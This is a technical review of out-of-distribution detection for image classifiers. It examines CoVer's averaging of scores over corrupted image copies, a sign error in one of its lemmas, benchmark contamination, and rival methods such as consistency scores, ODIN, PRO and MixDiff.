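The second term is the gain from adding the corrupted score. It is never negative, and it is zero only when d_c equals ρd. In the example, d is 2 and d_c is 1.33. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weights give a separation of 2.22 and an FPR95 of 28%. A plain average already achieves this for the narrow score in the table. At a correlation of 0.6, the best separation is 2.01, so no choice of weights would improve FPR95 by half a point.

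With suitable positive weights, adding the weaker, corrupted score can help only if d_c/d is greater than ρ. If the ratio is less than ρ, the best weight for the corrupted score is negative, and adding any positive amount of it makes detection worse. In the example, suitable weights help at correlations below 0.67, whereas a plain average with equal spreads helps only below 0.39.

Javid and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the measured AUROC of their combined score on 14 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and found an average error of about 3.7 percentage points. In one pair, the reconstruction error alone ranked images the wrong way round, yet giving it a moderate weight still improved detection because it was negatively correlated with the other score. The model is therefore useful for explaining how a bad score can help. But its average error on these pairs was larger than the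 one-point gain from contrast at severity 5, so it could not reliably have predicted that gain.

Other work on combining scores also reaches mixed conclusions. According to *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), summing scores is hard to justify without knowing how they depend on one another, although a sum does well when two normally distributed scores are independent and equally good. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) found that adding more scores sometimes made detection worse. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) notes that the distributions of detection scores differ in shape as well as spread, so rescaling the scores to the same range doesn't make them fully comparable.

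### The sign error in Lemma D.3

Zhang and colleagues use two bell curves as well, in an appendix that sets out to prove that CoVer lowers the false positive rate. Their Lemma D.3 rests on Assumption D.1, under which averaging lowers the ID mean more than the OOD mean and so narrows the gap, and on Assumption D.2, that the ID spread shrinks more than the OOD spread. At the 95% threshold, the formula in their proof is

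FPR95 = Φ((ID mean − OOD mean + 1.645 × ID spread) / OOD spread)

This formula has the wrong sign for the gap between the means. With means of 0.70 and 0.40 and standard deviations of 0.15, it gives a false positive rate of Φ(3.645), or 99.99%, when the detector actually accepts 36% of OOD images. It implies that moving the two populations further apart makes detection worse. In the proof, the narrowing gap is therefore one of the reasons the false positive rate falls, when a narrower gap should raise it.

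The formula gives the share of OOD scores *below* the point that 95% of ID scores fall under. This is the wrong direction, because the paper's detection rule accepts images with high scores as ID. The mistake may come from the paper that introduced NegLabel. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified detector that counts how many negative labels match an image. ID images match fewer of them, so that detector accepts low counts and the formula is correct. The two papers share two authors and describe the metric in nearly the same words, so the formula was probably copied without being adjusted for a score where high values mean ID.

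The NeurIPS version by Zhang and colleagues contains the same lemma and formula. In its checklist, they state that the paper includes no new theoretical results. The error does not affect the measured AUROCs and FPR95s because the experiments do not depend on the lemma. The correction given here is a new analysis and does not come from a published source.

With the sign corrected, the two assumptions pull in opposite directions. If the OOD spread stays the same, FPR95 falls only if

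1.645 × (fall in ID spread) > fall in gap

The assumptions don't guarantee this, because neither one specifies how large the changes are. Both of the following outcomes satisfy both assumptions.

| | ID mean | OOD mean | ID spread | OOD spread | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 36% |
| Average, small fall in ID spread | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 40% |
| Average, large fall in ID spread | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 31% |

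The lemma is false as stated because the first of these averages makes detection worse. A corrected version would have to assume that the ID spread falls enough to outweigh the narrower gap.

That may well happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues do not report the spreads, but their results for contrast at severity 5 give some evidence of it. On SUN and Places, averaging slightly lowered the AUROC, which is worse, but it also lowered FPR95, which is better (from 37.6% to 36.1% on SUN and from 44.7% to 44.1% on Places). If the ID and OOD spreads were equal both before and after averaging, the two measures would have to improve or worsen together.

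A larger fall in the ID spread can improve FPR95 even as AUROC gets worse. If the gap in the example falls from 0.30 to 0.255 and the ID spread from 0.15 to 0.115, while the OOD spread stays at 0.15, AUROC falls from 92% to 91% but FPR95 improves from 36% to 33%. This fits Assumption D.2, although a change in the shape of the ID distribution, such as fewer images with very low scores, could have the same effect.

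## How much does averaging improve detection in published tests?

In the CoVer tests that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, averaging lowered the mean FPR95 of every detector they combined it with, by 1 to about 12 percentage points.

Most of these tests use a benchmark that was already standard. The ID images come from ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet. The OOD images are plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and patterns, such as stripes, from Textures. The classifier is either CLIP or a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the mean FPR95 over the four OOD collections.

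| Network | Detector | Original image alone | With CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 66.95% | 61.41% |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 31.43% | 25.51% |
| ResNet-50 | ASH-B | 39.04% | 26.53% |
| ResNet-50 | ASH-S | 22.74% | 21.83% |
| CLIP | MCM | 42.73% | 34.88% |
| CLIP | NegLabel | 26.11% | 24.01% |

ASH-S is the version of ASH that scales the activations left after pruning, while ASH-B sets them all to one constant. ODIN, DICE and the energy score improved by 4 to 6 points, also on ResNet-50.

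The 39.04% for ASH-B should be 38.04%, the average of the results for the four collections. The 34.88% for MCM comes from corruptions that the paper does not name. Another table gives 36.62% for the twelve selected copies.

The gain also depends on the network. Across six other models that match images with text, CoVer lowered MCM's mean FPR95 by 1.0 points (a smaller CLIP) to 8.6 points (AltCLIP). With the smaller CLIP, it made detection slightly worse on iNaturalist and Places.

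### Where averaging hurt

A lower mean can hide a worse result on one collection. These are four examples.

| Detector | OOD collection | FPR95, original alone | FPR95, with CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | SUN | 20.95% | 28.84% |
| ASH-S | Textures | 11.88% | 13.92% |
| CLIPN | iNaturalist | 21.62% | 23.14% |
| DICE with ReAct | Textures | 28.07% | 28.95% |

NegLabel's mean improved only because of its gain on Places, the other scene collection, so these results don't show whether CoVer would help a user who expects unfamiliar scenes.

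ASH-S was the best of the ResNet-50 detectors before averaging and improved the least, by 0.9 points. Adding two corrupted copies of each image triples the number of passes through the network.

### The baseline for ASH-B

The largest gain in the first table, for ASH-B, is large mostly because its baseline was weak. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced ASH-B, reports a mean FPR95 of 22.73% for it on a ResNet-50 with the same four collections. That is better than the 26.53% that Zhang and colleagues got with CoVer, and it takes one pass instead of three.

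The difference probably comes from the score. The original experiments used the energy score by default, while Zhang and colleagues say in their appendix that they used the MSP for ASH-B and energy for ASH-S. The original paper also reports a result for ASH with a softmax score, 37.86%, which is close to the corrected baseline of 38.04%. Zhang and colleagues' ASH-S baseline, which uses energy, is within 0.1 points of the original result.

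CoVer improves ASH-B with the MSP by 11.5 points, but switching to the energy score improves it more. Zhang and colleagues do not report CoVer on ASH-B with energy, though their result for ASH-S suggests that the gain would be small.

Some of the comparisons with rival methods are also uneven. One table compares NNGuide, a score that uses the training images whose features lie closest to the test image's, with a method labelled "CoVer" that is actually CoVer combined with another method, ASH-B. On ResNet-50, this combination has an FPR95 of 26.53%, compared with 33.68% for NNGuide. CoVer with the MSP does much worse than NNGuide, at 61.41%. Adding CoVer to NNGuide is a better test, and this lowered FPR95 from 33.68% to 30.45%.

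The comparison with watermarking is weak evidence for CoVer because the learned watermark did worse than plain MSP with no watermark. Its FPR95 was 71.67%, compared with 66.95% for plain MSP.

### The same corruption for every detector

In the main results, each detector used its own corruptions, selected using images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues also tested a single copy of each image with brightness corruption at severity 1. This test is a fairer measure of averaging itself because all six detectors used the same corruption. The table compares its mean FPR95 with that from the selected corruptions, using the corrected baseline for ASH-B.

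| Detector | Original alone | With brightness (1) | With selected corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.4% | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| DICE | 34.8% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| ASH-B | 38.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |
| MCM | 42.7% | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| CLIPN | 29.7% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| NegLabel | 26.1% | 25.0% | 24.0% |

The shared copy kept half to two thirds of the gain for every detector except MCM, for which it kept only a fifth. Excluding ASH-B, which has a weak baseline, the average gain is about 2 points.

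Using fewer copies explains some of the shortfall in gain, so ReAct, which used one copy both times, gives the clearest comparison. Changing the corruption from brightness at severity 1 to contrast at severity 3 raised its gain from 3.3 to 5.9 points without extra computation.

Selecting corruptions on house numbers may have inflated the main results. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied this kind of problem for detectors with some part fitted to OOD images. They compared detectors that learned from half of an OOD collection and were tested on the other half with detectors that learned only from different collections. The difference in results is the part of the gain that comes from recognising a particular collection.

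The gap in AUROC was 1.9 points on ImageNet for a detector with thirteen adjustable weights, and 7.3 points for a linear rule fitted to all of the network's features. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set, as many researchers do, produced no measurable inflation.

CoVer's selection on house numbers resembles this last case, so the main results are probably not inflated in this way. But Lee and Kang did not test CoVer, and picking any combination of 90 settings allows much more freedom than tuning one constant.

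### Known objects in the OOD collections

Many of the benchmark's "OOD" images contain objects from ImageNet's classes, a more basic flaw that affects every detector tested on it. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular collections and counted those that showed such an object.

| Collection | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
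| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| Places | 59.5% |

They did not report a figure for SUN. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a known class. For instance, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other images the known object is incidental, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

A detector that recognises the zebra and accepts the image is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. We can write the effect as a formula. Let p be the share of images that show a known object, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. Then

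measured FPR95 = p × a + (1 − p) × f

A detector that rejected every truly OOD image in Places and accepted 95% of the images with known objects, which make up 59.5% of the dataset, would still have a measured FPR95 of 0.595 × 95%, or 57%. MCM with CoVer scored 41% on Places. Even if every image it accepted showed a known object, it must have rejected about a third of the images with known objects.

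CoVer's measured FPR95 falls if averaging makes it reject more images with known objects. For example, suppose a detector accepts 40% of the truly OOD images in Places and 50% of those with known objects, which gives a measured FPR95 of 46%. If averaging lowers the second figure to 40% and leaves the first alone, the measured FPR95 falls to 40%, although the detector catches no more truly OOD images than before. Blur or low contrast could easily make small background objects harder to recognise, but the published results do not separate the two kinds of image.

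Contamination can also make a better detector's advantage look smaller than it is. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from their Places sample and retested two detectors on a vision transformer. FPR95 fell by 20 points for the MSP and by 26 points for the Mahalanobis distance, the better detector.

The results on iNaturalist are the most trustworthy of the four because so few of its images contain known objects. With every ResNet-50 detector that Zhang and colleagues tested, CoVer lowered FPR95 more on iNaturalist than on the other three collections. The fall on iNaturalist was 10.5 points for the MSP, 7.0 for ReAct and 2.7 for ASH-S, so contamination can't explain the whole improvement.

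### Images that resemble known classes

Most of the standard OOD images are far from ImageNet's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a harder and cleaner test, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and removed any in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible. They also released cleaned samples of the popular OOD collections and "unit tests", which are simple synthetic images that a detector should easily reject.

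Zhang and colleagues tested ASH on all three, using ResNet-50. They do not say which version of ASH they used.

| OOD images | AUROC, ASH | AUROC, with CoVer | FPR95, ASH | FPR95, with CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 82.26% | 82.80% | 69.22% | 68.59% |
| Cleaned samples | 82.07% | 82.67% | 56.10% | 54.44% |
| Unit tests | 99.13% | 99.49% | 4.85% | 2.12% |

CoVer more than halved the errors on the unit tests, which were already easy, but barely changed the result on NINCO. FPR95 there fell by 0.63 points, or about 37 images if each counts equally. The sampling error of a single FPR95 on a collection of this size is about 0.6 points. The error in the difference may be smaller, since both detectors were tested on the same images, but the paper doesn't report enough to calculate it.

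The tests with CLIP show much the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran them on small subsets of ImageNet. ImageNet-10 has ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. ImageNet-20 has twenty classes that resemble those ten; for example, it has a wolf where ImageNet-10 has a dog. ImageNet-100 has a hundred classes.

| ID | OOD | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, with CoVer | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, with CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
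| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 98.60% | 98.68% | 6.00% | 4.10% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 97.69% | 97.60% | 17.07% | 14.58% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 86.50% | 86.38% | 66.18% | 65.55% |

CLIP already did well on the first two of these tests, although Zhang and colleagues describe all three as hard. On the third, which was difficult for CLIP, CoVer lowered FPR95 by 0.6 points, as it did on NINCO. AUROC got slightly worse in two of the three tests.

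Another test used OOD images that share a background with the ID images. The ID images show birds, some of them over water, and an OOD image might show a boat on water. FPR95 fell from 35.7% to 33.2%, while AUROC rose by only 0.2 points.

CLIP detects near-OOD images poorly. In *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations* (2025), MCM's FPR95 was 79% on NINCO, and it averaged 84% over two near-OOD collections and 44% over three far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 on NINCO, so their results don't show whether CoVer would help CLIP on that dataset.

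### Replications and newer results

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of CoVer, so the evidence that averaging improves detection comes from one research group. Other researchers have reproduced the results for MCM, the CLIP baseline, fairly closely. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) gives MCM an FPR95 of 31.9% on iNaturalist and 59.5% on Textures, compared with 31.0% and 57.8% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

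Several later comparisons leave out CoVer. It is not among the 21 detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues ran on ordinary classifiers, or among the main baselines listed in *DAVIS* (2026), which include ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE. The closest independent evidence comes from Kalita and Singh, who averaged confidence over mildly altered copies of CIFAR-10 images. On clean data, the average reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for the MSP. However, they were mainly trying to detect wrong predictions and used different alterations from CoVer's, so their result supports averaging in general more than it supports CoVer.

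On the four-collection benchmark, newer detectors have roughly matched the best results with CoVer. *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean FPR95 of 23.65% and an AUROC of 94.49% with CLIP. NegLabel with CoVer had 24.01% and 95.39%, so each is better on one measure. The difference in FPR95 is too small to mean much, since the result for NegLabel without CoVer differs by 0.7 points between the two papers.

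OT-DETECTOR also uses altered copies. It takes random crops of the test image and discards those that CLIP assigns to a different class from the original. From the rest, it selects the crops with the clearest top class and combines their features. It then matches a whole set of test images to the class names at once and scores each image by how well it fits, so, unlike in CoVer, an image's score can depend on the other images in the set.

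The lowest mean FPR95 that Zhang and colleagues report with ResNet-50 is 21.83%, for ASH-S with CoVer. The 2022 results for ASH, which used a single pass, were already within a percentage point of this.

The current best result is hard to name because researchers increasingly test on other networks and cleaner collections. Results on ResNet-50 also may not carry over to other networks. The energy score is clearly better than the MSP on ResNet-50, but it did worse on one of two other ImageNet networks in *DAVIS*, with a mean FPR95 over five collections of 80.5%, compared with 67.1% for the MSP. Zhang and colleagues tested no ordinary ImageNet classifier other than ResNet-50.

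Single-pass scores have also kept improving. Lee and Kang's VarRatio compares an image's distance to the nearest class with how much its distances to all the classes vary. It needs no OOD examples and has no constant to tune, and it beat a recent version of the Mahalanobis distance on 16 of 17 networks.

On near-OOD images, a stronger network can make far more difference than averaging. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, had an FPR95 3.8 times as high on their own collection as on NINCO, using the best detector for each. Their other figures put its FPR95 on their collection between 64% and 80%, which implies about 17% to 21% on NINCO, compared with 69% for ASH with CoVer on ResNet-50. EVA02-L is a much larger network with far more pretraining, so the two results don't reflect the same amount of compute, and it is unknown whether corrupted copies would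 improve its result.

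## Is it better to average scores or to measure how much they change?

CoVer scores an image and its corrupted copies, then averages the scores. A consistency score instead measures how much the prediction changes from copy to copy, and a small change suggests that the image is in-distribution (ID). The consistency score seems to follow directly from confidence mutation. If overconfident out-of-distribution (OOD) images lose more confidence under corruption than ID images, the size of the drop should identify them.

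The problem is that a measure of change throws away the level of confidence, as these three invented images show.

| Image | Original | Corrupted copy | Average | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.00 |

Images A and B have the same original score, and the confidence drop separates them more widely than the average does. But the drop also ranks image C as the safest of the three, although the classifier was never confident about it. Any detector that uses only the change will rate an image with low, steady confidence as safe.

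### How much weight should the change get?

Averaging and measuring the change are two settings of one formula:

score = S(x) − w × drop(x)

This is the original score when w = 0, CoVer with one copy when w = 1/2, and the corrupted copy's score when w = 1. As w grows further, the ranking depends less and less on the level, until it depends only on the drop.

In the model with two bell curves, suppose again that the gap between the ID and OOD means is 0.30 for the original score and 0.20 for the corrupted one, with spreads of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.2. The original score has an AUROC of 92%, and the average of the two scores has 94%. A detector that treats a small drop in confidence as a sign of an ID image has an AUROC of only 35%, worse than guessing, because ID images lose more confidence on average in this example.

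Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 65%, but a user would have to know in advance to reverse it. The right direction may depend on the network, since Kalita and Singh measured larger changes on OOD images with CIFAR-10 networks. Averaging doesn't have this problem as long as the original and corrupted scores are both higher for ID images.

The best value of w in this example is 0.35, or 0.10 if the correlation is 0.6. CoVer's weight of 0.5 is too large in both cases, and a score that uses only the change is much further from the best weighting. The drop is most useful here as a small correction to the original score. These numbers are invented, and only tests on real networks can show how much the level matters in practice.

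### Averaging before or after picking the top class

Test-time augmentation, which is older than CoVer, runs a classifier on several altered copies of an image and combines the outputs, usually to improve accuracy. It commonly averages the probabilities for each class and then picks the class with the highest average. Zhang and colleagues instead take the top probability from each copy and average those, even if they belong to different classes.

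Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, gives one copy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another copy 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Cat | Dog | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CoVer's score is the average of the two top probabilities, 0.8, so CoVer can't distinguish this image from one that the classifier labels "cat" with a probability of 0.8 in both copies. Averaging each class's probabilities before taking the top one gives 0.5, the lowest possible value with two classes.

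Averaging first never gives the higher score of the two. The scores are equal only if the same class comes top in every copy, so the difference between them, 0.3 in this example, measures how much the top class changes between copies. Averaging first therefore gives the level of confidence minus a penalty for these changes.

The effect is just as large for CLIP's MCM scores, relative to their narrow range. In the earlier example with 100 classes, the best similarity is 0.30, the rest are 0.20 and the score is 0.0110. If two copies of an image each match a different class name best, CoVer still gives 0.0110. Averaging first gives 0.0105, about halfway to 0.0100, the score of an image that matches every class name equally.

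Penalizing disagreement doesn't always help. ImageNet has many similar classes, and blurring a photograph of a husky might switch the classifier's prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The image is ID either way, but averaging first would lower its score. None of the studies discussed here compares the two orders on OOD images, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

### An early detector that used both

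Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, tried both approaches six years before CoVer. They mainly wanted to find wrong predictions on known classes. They mirrored each image, blurred it horizontally, converted it to greyscale, raised its contrast and changed its gamma, then compared the classifier's outputs on the original and the altered copies.

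They first used only the change, measured by the KL divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the original image and for one altered copy. On a classifier for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the AUROC for finding errors ranged from 70.8% with the grey copy to 80.9% with the mirrored one. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the original reached 80.7% without any copies, so running the classifier a second time gained at most 0.2 percentage points.

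They then trained a small network to predict errors from the logits, which let it learn how to combine the level of confidence with its changes. It reached 81.3% with the original image's logits and 84.6% with those of all five altered copies added. The copies therefore provided useful information when the detector could also use the level of confidence. The changes caused by different alterations were often only weakly correlated, which helps to explain why several copies worked better than one.

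Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tested unknown classes by training a classifier on eight of the STL-10 classes and treating the other two as unknown. They repeated this with ten different pairs. The average AUROC was 71.5% for the MSP, 71.6% for the small network without copies and 76.2% with copies, and the copies helped for all ten pairs. The unknown classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, so this is a near-OOD test, the kind on which CoVer gained little.

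However, the experiment also counted misclassified images of known classes as unknown, and the classifiers got only about 57% of the known images right. Much of the gain may therefore come from detecting these misclassifications. The method also needs much more preparation than CoVer. To create training examples for the small network without using the two unknown classes, the researchers held out each pair of the eight known classes in turn, which required 28 extra classifiers.

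### Kalita and Singh's comparison

The most thorough test of consistency scores is Kalita and Singh's study, which covers 201 evaluations with several kinds of network. They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

(share of copies that keep the class + 1 − average change in top probability) / 2

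The change is an absolute value, so a rise in confidence counts as much as a fall. If five of the six copies keep the class and the top probability changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.867.

Kalita and Singh first tested how well the score finds wrong predictions on clean images of known classes. The table gives the AUROC. For each "frozen" network, they kept the features learned from ImageNet and trained only a new last layer.

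| Networks | Runs | MSP | Consistency score | Share keeping the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional | 48 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 89.1% | 85.5% | 70.7% |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% |
| Mixed set of 13 models | 39 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 70.4% |

The consistency score did worse than the MSP in every group, although it needs seven passes instead of one. The remaining 36 runs, which used small ensembles, gave a similar result. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.3). Changing the weights of the two parts barely affected the result, and the best alternative measure of change raised the score only to 83.3%.

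The share of copies that keep the class did worst, partly because it is coarse. With six copies it can take only seven values, and most images keep their class in all six, so a detector can't rank those images against each other. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where a second check would be most useful, it was no better than guessing at finding errors (50.8%). The full consistency score reached 69.2% on these images, and the gap between the top two logits reached 77.3%.

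One of their networks is an especially clear example of the problem with low, steady confidence. They trained its last layer for only 50 steps, and the network classified 79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with an average confidence of just 0.26. Its average consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the 0.955 of a fully trained version whose average confidence was 0.96. The alterations barely changed the network's confidence because it was already so low.

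Averaging scores did better than measuring how much they change. Kalita and Singh also mirrored images and shifted them by two pixels, and used the average confidence over these views to find errors. This gave an AUROC of 93.9% on the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, but only matched the MSP, at 86.5%, in the mixed set of 13 models. Kalita and Singh don't specify whether they averaged before or after picking the top class.

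The mixed set still gives the fairest comparison between averaging and measuring change, because both used the same mirrored and shifted views. The share of views that agreed on the class reached 74.2%, about 12 points below their average confidence. Some of that difference must arise because counting agreements is a coarse measure. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging can improve the estimate of how likely a prediction is to be correct, while agreement is mostly a noisier version of the original confidence. This fits their finding that the redundancy condition nearly holds on clean images.

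### Consistency on out-of-distribution images

Kalita and Singh made five predictions before they tested OOD images and images altered to deceive the classifier. The two about OOD images were that consistency would not beat the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD images, and that it would not beat the MSP on near-OOD images. Both predictions held. The table gives the AUROC on the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the far-OOD images and CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD ones.

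| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Consistency, all six alterations | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Consistency, noise only | 91.0% | 84.6% |

With all six alterations, consistency was 4.9 points behind the MSP on house numbers and 0.9 points behind on CIFAR-100. With noise alone, it beat the MSP on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result and could have singled out any of the six alterations afterwards, so it needs to be confirmed on other OOD images. The 42 runs are also not independent, since they all used the same collection of house numbers and each network appears in three of them.

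Still, the result suggests that the choice of alteration matters as much for consistency as for CoVer. On the frozen networks, JPEG compression, one of the six alterations, changed the predicted class of 22% of ID images (CIFAR-10), compared with 6% for noise and 3% for brightness, although it changed the pixels less than brightness did. If an alteration often changes the predicted class of ID images, such a change is weak evidence that an image is OOD.

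Another of the five predictions was that no score based on altered copies would beat the MSP at finding errors on clean images. This prediction was wrong, because average confidence beat the MSP. But Kalita and Singh did not test average confidence on OOD images, so their study doesn't compare averaging with consistency on the task CoVer was designed for. They recommend reserving consistency checks for images on which confidence is known to be misleading, such as noisy ones.

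### Methods that choose the alteration

CoVer applies the same corruptions to every image. Other methods choose an alteration to suit each image, or compare how an alteration affects the image with how it affects known images. They differ in what they keep and how much of the model they need to access.

| Method | Alteration | Final score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVer with MSP | Fixed corruptions | Average confidence | Outputs |
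| ODIN | A nudge that raises confidence | Confidence after the nudge | Gradients |
| PRO | Repeated nudges that lower the score | Lowest score found | Gradients |
| MixDiff | Blending with other images | Original score plus a comparison | Outputs and some known images |

A gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Computing it takes a backward pass through the network, which requires access to its weights. A company that offers its classifier only through an online service would not normally give users that access.

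**ODIN.** Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which works as follows:

1. Run the classifier and divide its logits by a large temperature T, such as 1,000, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of the top probability's logarithm with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, in the direction that raises the top probability.
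4. Run the classifier on the altered image and use the new top probability, again with temperature T, as the score.

The nudge tends to raise confidence more on ID images than on OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups. ODIN then uses only the confidence after the nudge, not the size of the increase.

The high temperature also changes what the score measures. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1,000, the top probability is 0.33411, just above the 0.33333 of a uniform guess. This excess is almost exactly proportional to the top logit's distance above the average logit, so ODIN ranks images by that distance. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally improves the separation more than the nudge does. ODIN's results are therefore weak evidence about whether altering images helps.

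Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on crops from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. It cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 38.9% to 23.4% for another. They tuned T and ε separately for each OOD collection, using 1,000 of its images, although they report that the choice of tuning images appeared unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) replaced this step with a search for ε that needs no OOD images.

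Later results vary. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests with ResNet-50, ODIN had a mean FPR95 of 51%, compared with 67% for the MSP. But on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report 64% for ODIN and 37% for the MSP. They attribute this to the nudge raising false confidence on near-OOD images, while confidence on most ID images is already too close to 1 to rise. The temperature may also contribute, since the energy score, which also avoids the ordinary softmax probability, did worse than the MSP in the same test, at 48%.

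**PRO.** Chen and colleagues reverse the nudge. Their method, PRO (Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection), looks for the lowest score near the image:

1. Score the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score and change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. Score the altered image and repeat, up to seven times.
4. Use the lowest of all these scores, including the original's.

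Suppose an ID image's score starts at 0.90 and changes to 0.86, 0.83 and 0.84 over three steps, while an OOD image's score starts at 0.90 and changes to 0.70, 0.52 and 0.55. PRO keeps the lowest score for each image, 0.83 and 0.52, because a step can overshoot and raise the score, as the last step does for both images. Like CoVer, PRO uses a level of confidence rather than the size of the drop, so an image whose score stays at 0.30 gets a score of 0.30.

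The table gives FPR95 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, with PRO applied to the MSP.

| OOD images | MSP | ODIN | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1% | 77.0% | 38.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 43.3% | 75.4% | 32.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 23.6% | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| House numbers | 25.8% | 68.6% | 22.3% |
| Textures | 35.0% | 67.7% | 32.9% |
| Places | 42.5% | 70.3% | 33.9% |
| Mean | 37.2% | 63.8% | 31.4% |

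PRO helped most on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the two near-OOD collections, where CoVer's gains have been small. But the mean AUROC rose only from 89.8% to 90.1%, so most of the benefit is near the 95% threshold. A score based on the distance to the nearest training images did better than PRO on this network, reaching a mean FPR95 of 27.5% without using altered copies.

PRO worked better on a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand altered images. Adding it to the MSP lowered FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.4%. Adding it to GEN, a score that uses several of the largest class probabilities, lowered FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8%, much lower than any method without PRO.

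Chen and colleagues give a partial theoretical reason. Suppose training keeps the average worst-case loss on ID images below E, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. If the top class is the true class, the lowest confidence a nudge can produce averages more than exp(−E) over ID images, or about 0.82 when E = 0.2. Training sets no such limit for OOD images, but the argument doesn't show that their confidence will fall.

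The gain nearly disappeared on larger problems. On a standard CIFAR-100 network, PRO with the MSP raised near-OOD FPR95 from 54.8% to 56.1%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 65.7% to 65.0% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 51.5% to 52.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation lowered the scores of ID images more when a network had more classes, which leaves a smaller difference between ID and OOD images. CoVer lowered the MSP's FPR95 by 5.5 points on the same type of ImageNet network, though on a different set of OOD collections. Searching for the most damaging alteration is therefore not necessarily better than using a fixed corruption.

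### Comparing the change with a reference

Lee and colleagues designed MixDiff, the blending method mentioned earlier, for models that return only their outputs. It works as follows:

1. Find the class that the model predicts for the test image.
2. Blend the test image with an auxiliary image, pixel by pixel, and measure the model's uncertainty about the result.
3. Blend several known images of the predicted class with the same auxiliary image, average the model's outputs for them, and measure the uncertainty of that average.
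4. Subtract the second uncertainty from the first, and average the differences over several auxiliary images and blending ratios.
5. Multiply this average by a constant γ and add it to the uncertainty of the original test image.

Suppose the model calls a train a bus with an uncertainty of 0.10, which rises to 0.60 after blending. Real buses blended in the same way have an uncertainty of 0.35. With γ = 1, MixDiff adds the difference of 0.25 to the original 0.10, giving a final uncertainty of 0.35. A real bus that starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.38 gets a final uncertainty of 0.13. An image with high, steady uncertainty still gets a high final score, because MixDiff adds the comparison to the original score instead of replacing it.

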